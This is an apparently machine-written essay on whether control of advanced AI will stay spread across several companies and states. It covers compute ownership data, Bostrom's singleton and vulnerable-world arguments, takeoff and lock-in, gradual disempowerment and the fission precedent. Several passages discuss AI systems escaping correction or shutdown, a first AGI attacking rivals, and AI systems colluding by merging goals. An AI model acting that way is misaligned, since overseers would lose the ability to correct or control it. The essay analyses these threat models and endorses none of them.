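# Whether distributed control of advanced AI will last

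## What distributed control of AI means, and who holds which part of it

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The companies compete with one another, as do the two governments, and no company, state or international body can direct or stop them all. This arrangement is new, and nobody designed it. It may be an equilibrium, meaning that it sustains itself, or it may give way to one dominant company or state, government-run AI development, an international limit, or AI systems that people no longer control.

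If rivalry among several developers is an equilibrium, governments should prepare for a long period in which any dangerous capability that one developer reaches soon turns up elsewhere, and in which rules have to work among rivals who distrust each other. If it is only a stage, it is more urgent to work out what comes next and who will be in charge, because some of the possible successors would be very hard to undo (writers on AI call this lock-in). A government that wrongly believes one winner must emerge has a reason to race, which gives its rivals a reason to race too, while a government that wrongly trusts the balance to hold may discover its mistake too late to act.

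In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political analyst Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI developer Inflection AI at the time, described two possible futures for the few firms then leading the field. Those firms might keep their advantage for the foreseeable future, or many smaller players might overtake them as free models and low costs of entry led to the uncontrolled spread of AI. Bremmer and Suleyman did not say which future was likelier. Three years later, both have partly happened, in different parts of the industry.

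### What the terms mean

Distributed control of AI means that several companies and states each decide on their own AI development, and none can direct or stop all the others. Developers are still subject to law. In 2026 they face export controls, copyright suits, privacy law, the European Union's AI Act and, in some places, duties that begin once the training of a model exceeds a set amount of computing. But no single authority has power over every developer. A court in New York can give orders to OpenAI, for example, but not to Alibaba's researchers in Hangzhou.

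Control of AI can be distributed even when its holders are unequal. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips still counts if it decides for itself what to build. The public doesn't need a share either. Control is distributed in this sense even if only a few dozen executives and officials hold it, so long as they don't all answer to the same person.

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with software that does arithmetic on them. In training, a developer (a company or public body that trains models) runs huge amounts of text and other material through the model and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished file to answer a question or do a job. One answer takes very little computing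 compared with training, but the answers add up. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it used about half its computing for research and training and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The industry calls this computing work compute, counts it in arithmetic operations, and uses the same word for the chips that do it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

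Some developers keep a model's weights on machines they control and sell only its outputs. Others publish the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, run and build on. This difference greatly affects control, because a developer can cut off a closed model's customers at any time but cannot take back weights that others have already copied.

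### Who holds what in late 2026

Any account of the industry relies heavily on Epoch AI, a research institute, because OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. Epoch estimates the other developers' capacity from financial filings, analysts' reports, customs records and the power use of data centres, and its ranges are wide.

Very few companies control the supply of AI chips. The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and Nvidia's made up over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for contract chipmaking of every kind, including phone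 chips, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the special memory that AI chips need. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

TSMC's chokepoint gives it only limited control over AI, though. If it refused every order, the growth of compute would nearly stop, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI found that developers were still training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. TSMC also sells to competing companies and cannot tell anyone what to build.

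China also has its own, much smaller chip supply chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also far less powerful, so its 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip used as the common unit), under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Chinese chain isn't fully separate. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which American export controls now put largely out of reach. Still, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, in the newsletter aicentral, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. If that is right, cutting China off from Nvidia would slow its developers but not stop them.

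Ownership of the data centres where the chips run is also concentrated, and increasingly so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which goes by where chips ended up, puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

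Governments own little of the computing power used for advanced AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows that companies' share of the performance of the largest AI supercomputers rose while the share held by governments and universities fell. Price is one likely reason. A single OpenAI site, Stargate Abilene, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

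However, owning compute is different from using it. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of how much compute the five leading American developers were using in December 2025, and lists the owners of that compute as described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
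| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own company |

The intervals overlap too much to say firmly which developer led. The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Google's 5 million or so made up a quarter of the world's total, so these five developers were using roughly 30% of it. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. The companies that rent out computing power often compete with their customers. Google rents to Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents to both Anthropic and Google. A supplier could in principle shut a rival down by ending the lease, but it would lose the rent, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have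 made sure to have more than one supplier.

Frontier models come from a somewhat larger group. Besides the five American developers, it includes Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Zhipu and, on a smaller scale, Mistral in Europe. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" and the count is two years old, but it gives the right order of magnitude for Europe's share.

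When a model's weights are published, any number of people can hold them. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, counted four Chinese models among the top five open-weight models and noted that European firms, including Siemens, have been trying Chinese models. The supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies being willing to keep publishing them. Meta, which did more than anyone to popularise open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026, according to aicentral. Using the weights well can also take a lot of hardware. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so serving it to millions of people requires a data centre.

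AI's many customers concentrate their spending on a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Customers' power comes from their ability to switch developers, which the large cloud companies make fairly easy by offering rival developers' models side by side.

The legal powers belong to states. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts dealings between states and AI companies into four kinds, by which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. A state can break up a company, fine it, demand audits, forbid exports or cut off its electricity. It can also subsidise a company and give it priority access to chips. A company can comply, lobby, threaten to move abroad, or keep the workings of its models secret so that regulators can't judge them. The state's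 powers probably work best on things that are hard to move, such as chip factories and data centres, and worst on model files that have already left the country.

Bremmer and Suleyman concluded in 2023 that whichever firms came out ahead, "the AI revolution will take place outside government". Spending figures support this, with Segal comparing $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. But political events have gone against it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands the companies in China, though Bremmer and Suleyman had already allowed for China as an exception.

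Control of advanced AI is still distributed, though much less evenly than the number of companies would suggest. No one yet has the power to direct or stop all the others, but the United States government comes closest. The five developers in the table are American, most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the US and its allies restrict the sale of the machines and memory that China would need to catch up. But the US government has no authority over developers in China, cannot recall published weights, and has not so far tried to command all of its own companies at once.

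### Stability, and why lasting so far is weak evidence

Two cafés face each other across a street. A burst pipe shuts one of them for a week, and its customers cross over to the other. The extra customers make the queue there long, so most of them drift back when the shut café reopens, and the effect of the shock fades.

Now suppose the pupils at a school are split between two messaging apps. One app breaks down for a week, and some of its users move to the other. Each pupil who moves gives friends a reason to move too, and by the time the broken app works again, nobody is left on it to write to. The shock was the same size as before, but this time its effect grew because getting ahead made it easier to get further ahead.

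Both pairs might have stood side by side for ten years before the bad week, and an observer who only counted years would have thought them equally secure. An arrangement is stable if it tends to return to its earlier state after a shock. One that has lasted may not have met a serious shock yet. Stability also depends on the size of the shock, since a café that survives a week's closure may not survive a year's.

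AI development has some feedback that extends the leaders' advantage and some that reduces it. Imitation, open weights, suppliers who sell to anyone, and states' reluctance to depend on one another all reduce it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, bases a forecast on the last of these. It argues that military spending, demand for home-grown technology and a possible fall in AI valuations could produce an industry with many centres, which one or two actors would find hard to dominate. It calls its conclusions speculative, and ownership of compute became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025. But its point about valuations matters because, if investors become less willing to pay for frontier models, cheaper models that are good enough may become more important, and many more countries can make those.

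Leading AI companies can extend their lead because better models bring in revenue, which pays for compute that helps make still better models. Epoch AI observes that this has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown. It also notes that a company already using a large share of the world's chips can expand its compute only a little faster than chip production grows. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would give the leaders a stronger advantage. Segal warns that if this works, and if compute and capital remain as important as they are now, countries that are behind may never catch up. Nobody yet knows whether the forces that widen the lead are stronger than those that limit it.

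### Five ways the arrangement could end

1. One company dominates. A developer gets so far ahead, perhaps by recursive self-improvement, that its rivals can neither match its models nor defend themselves against what those models can do. It would need chips, data centres and electricity on the way there, all of them within reach of some government, so that government would have to fail to notice, fail to act, or approve.

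2. One state dominates. Its developers may go on competing at home, but foreign ones no longer matter, because the state has starved them of chips, outrun them, or forced them to stop. The United States starts nearest to this position. Complete domination, by a state or a company, would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

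3. Governments take over their developers. They might nationalise them, or leave the shares where they are and command the companies through contracts and security law. Strictly speaking, control would remain distributed if several states did this, since none could direct the others. But the companies would drop out as independent deciders, and a contest among many firms would become a contest among two or three states. Whether fewer parties would find it easier to agree, or would only arm faster, is open to argument.

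4. States agree on a verified limit. They might cap the compute that any training run may use, with verification, meaning some way for each state to check that the others keep the agreement. The narrowness of the chip supply helps here, because a few factories and some very large buildings are easier to watch than thousands of laboratories. Published weights count against it. Under such a limit a power to stop every developer would exist for the first time, but the states would hold it jointly.

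5. People lose control to AI systems. The systems act on aims that nobody chose for them, and their operators can no longer correct them or switch them off. Bremmer and Suleyman mentioned this in 2023 and called it speculative. It differs from the other four in that no person or institution ends up in charge, and it doesn't depend on any of them happening first. Rivals in a hurry could bring it about, and so could a single winner with nobody left to check its work.

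One of these could easily lead to another. If a company were about to dominate, its government would have a very strong reason to take it over. A government that had taken over the leading developer might then dominate other states, or frighten them into an agreement.

Uncontrolled spread, the other future that Bremmer and Suleyman described, is not on the list. If thousands of groups could build frontier models, none could direct or stop all the others, so control would be more distributed than it is now. A verified limit would be far harder to reach, because inspectors would have to check thousands of places.

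## Bostrom's argument that one controller will emerge, and the replies

The best-known argument that distributed control will not last comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it covers more than AI. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, with one decision-maker at the top. He called the question open but thought the hypothesis was more likely true than not.

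His definition of a singleton is broad. A singleton must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced. People inside it could still disagree and compete, as they do in a liberal democracy. The hypothesis could therefore come true without any company or state winning a race in AI. A treaty body with real powers to tax and enforce would be a singleton, though a treaty that only capped the size of training runs probably would not. Evidence that humanity will eventually unify in some form is therefore only weak evidence that one AI developer will dominate.

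Bostrom argues that people have long organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and that this trend will end with one unit if it continues. He notes that better surveillance and lie detection may make a large domain easier to rule, although cryptography may make it harder. He also expects demand for a central authority, because independent powers find it hard to stop arms races among themselves. A catastrophe could increase that demand, as the two world wars increased demand for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

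The trend toward larger political units is not very convincing evidence that one controller will emerge. The number of sovereign states has risen since 1945, as empires broke up, and the United Nations cannot command its larger members. Many earlier mergers also happened because small states joined together or absorbed one another under pressure from outside rivals, which a world state would not have. The demand for coordination is a better reason to expect a single controller, but two world wars produced only fairly weak institutions.

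### From a lead to control

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how AI in particular could produce a singleton. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, this depends on whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to completely dominate the world. A fast takeoff, in which an AI system's ability rises rapidly to far beyond the human level, makes such a lead more likely.

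If two projects' systems double in capability every month and one project is three months ahead, its system is eight times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles only once a year, the same three-month lead makes the system 19% more capable. In some historical cases Bostrom examined, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so an ordinary lead could be decisive in a fast takeoff. The rival may still be far behind even if it begins its own takeoff before the leader finishes.

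Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) lists recursive self-improvement as the first of two assumptions behind the singleton hypothesis. A general AI system might be able to modify its own processes and add to its own hardware far more easily than people can. Each gain would make further gains easier, so takeoff would be fast.

A decisive advantage would lead to a single controller only if its holder used it. Bostrom expects a superintelligent system to be more likely to use one than a group of humans would be. One commenter on Grace's post attributes this difference to risk aversion. If acting gave a government an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, it would probably hold back, while an AI system without that aversion might go ahead.

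The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same post, replies that new technologies rarely give small groups this kind of power and usually spread across the whole world, or in wartime across a coalition. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a strong reason to sell or lease the technology, since most technologies are worth more when more people use them. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

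That estimate is dated, because the leading projects are no longer small. The jump that Christiano found unlikely in 2014, from a billion dollars to $10 trillion, is a 10,000-fold gain. OpenAI's Abilene site alone costs $32 billion, and a project of that size would need only about a 300-fold gain to reach $10 trillion. That is still a very large jump, and the comparison is rough because a construction cost isn't an annual budget.

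A second commenter objected that a project doesn't need half the world economy, because it might be enough to control the main armies or to steal faster than others can produce. Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its own assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. If he is right, a company that pulled far ahead would probably end up under its government's control rather than dominating the world. He did see one realistic way for a small player to win. The relative value of different resources might change so abruptly that a company's share of the world's total rose from 0.01% to 90%. Recursive self-improvement could cause such a change by making AI research capacity worth more than almost anything else.

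The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there will be a sudden jump. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post for the same reading group, calls him perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that several powers are more likely than one. In a passage that Grace quotes, Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, says he never saw the choice of architecture, or overall system design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He says getting many details right mattered far more.

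If that is how AI improves, a lead consists of thousands of small advances, which leak as engineers change jobs, customers study the product, and researchers elsewhere work out the same trick. No single project makes more than a fraction of the advances, so each depends on leaks from the others, and growth stays spread across the industry. Hanson's rule has at least one large exception, the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. This single advance made a great difference, and nearly every leading language model now uses it. But it still fits his point about leaks, since Google's rivals built their companies on it.

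Even if a leading developer keeps its advances secret, the rest of the economy has to adopt them before they give it power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology", and if it is normal in the way electricity was, adoption will be slow. Building power stations, winning court cases and retraining armies would still take time after a better model was released, so governments and competitors would have years to react. AI research itself, the activity that matters for recursive self-improvement, may be an exception, because a developer can use a new model in its own research at once without having to persuade outside customers.

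Both sides can easily miss Grace's distinction between how capable AI systems are together and who controls them. All the copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different people control different copies. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that a single giant mind will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence, and argue that earlier evolutionary transitions are a better guide. They may well be right about how intelligence will be organised, but it doesn't follow that control will be distributed. A million cooperating AI systems could all belong to one company, and Bostrom's singleton can contain any number of minds.

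### Companies that never grow too big

If no project leaps ahead, several AI powers could still merge into one later. The Productivity Readers blog post *Superintelligence* (2020), which summarizes the eleventh chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two ways he considers. A second technological leap could give one power a decisive advantage, or the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

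Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, adds an economic route to a single controller. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. Larger companies already have an advantage in many industries, because they can spread fixed costs over more sales and because a bigger network is more useful to each member. The difficulty of coordinating people limits how large companies grow, and it rises faster than the headcount. Ten employees make 45 pairs who might misunderstand or work against each other, and a hundred make 4,950. Staff hide their mistakes, departments fight over budgets, and managers spend much of their time checking on other people.

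If all the workers were instead AI systems that shared the chief executive's aims, Dai argues, nearly all the costs that come from conflicting aims would disappear, and the company could grow much bigger. Considering only efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy. A country that foresaw this might nationalise everything productive, put it under a single system loyal to its leader or a small ruling group, and outcompete any country that refused to do the same.

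But conflicting aims are only one limit on size. Copies of one system share the same blind spots, so a single flaw could bring down the whole enterprise. Competing designs may also produce more new ideas, and specialised systems might do better than one system that does everything.

The bigger difficulty is that if the United States and China both have good AGI, both can reorganise in this way, and neither gains on the other. Dai's mechanism would then turn many companies into two or three enormous blocs, which looks more like government takeover than a singleton. He had earlier suggested a way that even these blocs might join up. AI systems might coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by merging their utility functions (the numerical scores by which a system ranks outcomes) into one. Today's language models have no explicit utility function to merge, so this remains speculation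 about other kinds of system.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

In the arguments so far, one power wins or several join together. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason why the present order might be untenable even if nobody is ahead. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

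The world, he says, is now in a semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

- Preventive policing is weak. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is weak. There is no dependable way to solve worldwide coordination problems, above all when vital national security interests are involved.
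- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

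Each feature matters for a different kind of danger. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to, but among billions of people a few would, and catching most of them would not be enough. Other cases involve ordinary people. A weapon that favours whoever strikes first can push two frightened governments into war, and a cheap but polluting process can tempt millions of people to do a little harm each. Bostrom also considers bad luck, in which everyone coordinates well but goes ahead with a technology whose danger nobody saw.

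AI developers work in this condition. If an open-weight model gave its users an easy way to kill large numbers of people, no authority could recall the copies, and the outcome would depend on the worst-intentioned people who had one. If each developer believes its rivals will continue regardless, each has a reason to accept a risk they would all rather avoid.

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold only limited promise. The third could in principle leave many states in place, each policing its own territory. But one lax state would be enough to make it fail, and policing citizens would not stop a race between governments. So the argument leads towards strong global governance, which, if effective, comes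 close to being a singleton by his broad definition.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The urn is a crude model of invention because people choose what to work on, some inventions protect against others, and each discovery changes the danger of the next. Even if the hypothesis is true, a singleton might not form. The hypothesis is that the world will suffer devastation unless it changes, and the world might well fail to change.

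The remedy has dangers too. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that when one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example, and that none of these responses would work against a bad singleton. Surveillance good enough to identify every would-be mass murderer would also expose every dissident.

### Whether a reversible arrangement must end in an irreversible one

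These arguments suggest a more general one. Distributed control could end in any year, and some of the arrangements that might replace it would be permanent. Given enough time, then, the world must end up in a permanent one.

The second step relies on lock-in. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, lieutenants plotted or stronger neighbours invaded. A singleton would have no neighbours, and Bostrom thinks it might stay stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technology let it prevent every internal challenge.

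Software could also remove the problem of succession. Carl Shulman describes how this might work with emulations, which are human minds copied into computers. An organisation could save a copy of one loyal emulation, test it in staged situations, and make as many duplicates as it needed, all with the same initial loyalties. Because experience might change the duplicates' values, they would consent to being deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies. Nobody can copy a human mind yet, but an AI model is already a file that its owner can duplicate, test and restore. The method would preserve whatever aims the model had, including any that its makers never intended.

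Lock-in is therefore plausible enough to take seriously, but the general argument doesn't show that it must happen. Simple arithmetic shows why. The table starts from a 1% chance in the first year that distributed control gives way to something irreversible. It then shows the probability that distributed control survives, depending on what happens to that yearly chance afterwards. The 1% is only an example, because nobody has measured the real chance.

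| Yearly chance of an irreversible end | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Falls ever more slowly (to 0.5% after one century, 0.25% after three) | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Halves in one step at the end of each century | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| Halves smoothly over each century | 49% | 24% | 24% |

If the risk is constant, the general argument is right, and distributed control will almost certainly end within a thousand years. In the second row the risk falls every year, but so slowly that permanent survival is still impossible. In the last two rows distributed control has a real chance of lasting for ever. Permanent survival is possible only if the yearly risks, added up over the whole future, come to a finite total. A constant risk of even one in a million each year makes that total infinite.

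For the smooth decline in the last row, the chance of lasting forever is roughly $e^{-hT/\ln 2}$, where *h* is the starting yearly chance of ending and *T* is the number of years it takes to halve. A starting chance of 10% a year that halved every ten years would give the same 24%, but one that took a century to halve would give less than one in a million. If the next decades are especially dangerous, the chance of lasting depends heavily on whether governments and developers reduce the danger within years or generations.

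So the general argument needs the premise that the risk won't fall fast enough, as well as unlimited time. Bostrom's urn gives some support for that premise, since every new invention is another draw. Defences, treaties and a slowdown in discovery would count against it.

The calculation also counts only irreversible endings, and several of the possible endings could be reversed. Governments have nationalised industries and later sold them, and states have left treaties. Suppose distributed control has a 1% chance of ending each year, and whatever replaces it has a 0.5% chance of breaking up again. In the long run, the world would spend about a third of its time under distributed control and would never settle into a final state. The most important factor is how many of the possible endings would include the means to make the new arrangement permanent.

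Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them early. That makes sense even to someone who thinks lock-in improbable. A developer or state has a reason to accept limits on the winner only until it knows whether it will win.

### Whether several AI powers would be safer than one

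Many people who expect a singleton would prefer to avoid one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. In their example, each new AGI has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats the rest, humanity has a one in ten chance of a friendly ruler. If many systems survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might get by as members of a coalition, much as small states influence large ones.

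This reasoning depends on the systems' values being independent of one another. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65%. But developers train their models by similar methods on much of the same text, and they copy one another's techniques. A mistake in a shared method could make nearly every system hostile, and ten systems would then be little safer than one. Even a friendly minority might not help much if the hostile majority could make a deal at humanity's expense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves worry most about lasting conflict, in which humans could die as bystanders to a war between machines. They accept that if such wars were likely, gambling on a single system might be safer.

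They also model whether several powers would survive long enough to matter. A first AGI starts out, and a second follows after a lag. Once each has finished its takeoff, the first needs some time to plan and carry out an attack, and the second needs some time to set up a defence. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

If the lag is 90 days and an attack takes 30, the second system loses even if it could defend itself in one day, because it isn't yet a serious power when the attack comes. If the lag is 5 days and the defence takes 10, the second system is protected after 15 days, and the same attack comes too late. Takeoff speed, which matters so much to Bostrom, doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both systems. It would matter if a faster takeoff left the first system better prepared to attack.

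The model doesn't favour the outcome that its inventors prefer. In their example, the lag is months long, attack and defence take days, and the probability of a single winner is at least 92%. Lags of months are realistic for some pairs of systems today, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. However, the model assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can, that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival, and that the two sides never bargain. It also leaves out governments. States with nuclear weapons have a way to deter an attack before any AGI exists, and a system that could disable those weapons in a few days would have to be extraordinarily capable.

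The case for several powers is strongest when their mistakes are independent and conflict is rare. It seems reasonable to assume both for companies that compete under the same law, but these assumptions are much harder to defend for states in an arms race or for AI systems built almost identically.

### An outcome in which nobody wins

Several AI powers could hold one another in check while people lose control of all of them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" in their 2025 paper of that title. Competition alone can cause it, without a coup or a hostile AI.

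A freight company that has a manager approve every quote could lose customers to one whose AI system sets prices and routes within seconds, until it stops requiring approval. Both companies would then have removed managers from the decision, though neither wanted to. Banks that review each trade and armies that wait for an officer's order can face the same pressure.

The process extends beyond business decisions. Companies, and to a large extent governments, serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. As AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments need people less. A state that draws most of its revenue from data centres can ignore a strike without losing much revenue. Citizens may keep the vote but have less money and bargaining power to back it, and understand less about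 institutions that AI systems increasingly run. Each step is small and looks sensible to whoever takes it, but after enough steps the process may be impossible to reverse.

*Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's version of the economics. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live on. All income goes to the owners of capital, who become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

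The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls a world like this AI polytheism. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), he says that with a single ruling AI, people at least have a clear task, which is to give it the right values. With perhaps trillions of systems in some sort of economic or military equilibrium, it is much less clear what would keep human values alive. He takes up the question in his essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), and warns that all of it is highly speculative. A more pessimistic commenter on *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a discussion of a talk on the subject, argues that humans often cooperate even when cheating would benefit them, but that this works only while just humans are involved and collapses once fast, flexible and selfish AI systems can exploit it.

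One objection is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders can dismiss a board and voters can tax capital, so a society could still live well from AI it doesn't operate. *Superintelligence 17* mentions a proposal to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, to make up for the falling value of their work. Ownership would do more to prevent poverty than to keep people in control, because it is a legal claim that depends on enforcement by courts and police, and by any AI systems that do their work.

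Economists also reply that machines may keep making human work more valuable. Tyler Cowen, an economist quoted in the same post, expects smart machines to complement people, but he thinks the gains will go mainly to those who are good at working with them and that many others will become something like personal servants. So even on his optimistic view, most people's bargaining power might shrink.

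The strongest objection seems to be that people could foresee gradual disempowerment. If AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners can ask them where things are heading, and people who see that they are all losing control can pass laws to stop it. A country can require every company to get human approval for important decisions, so that no company loses customers by complying. No legislature can impose such a rule on all countries, and a state that insists on human approval may fall behind one that doesn't. Between countries, then, gradual disempowerment is another coordination problem of the kind that leads Bostrom to expect a singleton. An agreement among a few governments might be enough to deal with it if they reached one while they still depended on their citizens.

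Control might also pass to the few people who own or command the machines, rather than to the machines themselves. That small group would then use AI to dominate everyone else. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart early on, because in both cases most people's work and consent stop mattering. They differ in whether anyone could still change course. Counting developers and states would not reveal either outcome, since a dozen companies in several countries could still be competing.

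## Two precedents: nuclear fission and encryption

Nuclear fission and public-key encryption both came from scattered researchers who published openly, and the American government tried to control both. It owned all the bomb material in the country within eight years of the discovery of fission. It restricted exports of encryption for fifty years, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. If AI turns out like fission, governments will probably take over from the companies. If it turns out like encryption, governments may slow its spread for a while but won't stop it.

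### Fission: from open science to state ownership

The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep nuclear chain reactions secret before anyone knew how to start one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). His colleagues thought the physics unworkable and the secrecy improper. In December 1938, researchers discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released two or more neutrons, they could split more atoms, and the reaction might grow into an explosion.

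In March 1939 groups at Columbia University in New York and in Paris independently found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and a few friends persuaded the Columbia group to hold back its papers, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Most of the other physicists were ready to join, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and needed published results to raise money for nuclear power. The request also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and a mistaken news report had convinced his team that the Americans had already published. In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

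Self-censorship worked a year later, when the war had changed people's minds. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors and proposed that a committee vet every paper on fission. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help. The committee came late, but some valuable secrets remained. Enrico Fermi at Columbia had already agreed, reluctantly, to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

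Governments then took over the work. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, began in October 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945 (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Britain had started first, but it had more pressing uses for its resources and joined the American project as a junior partner.

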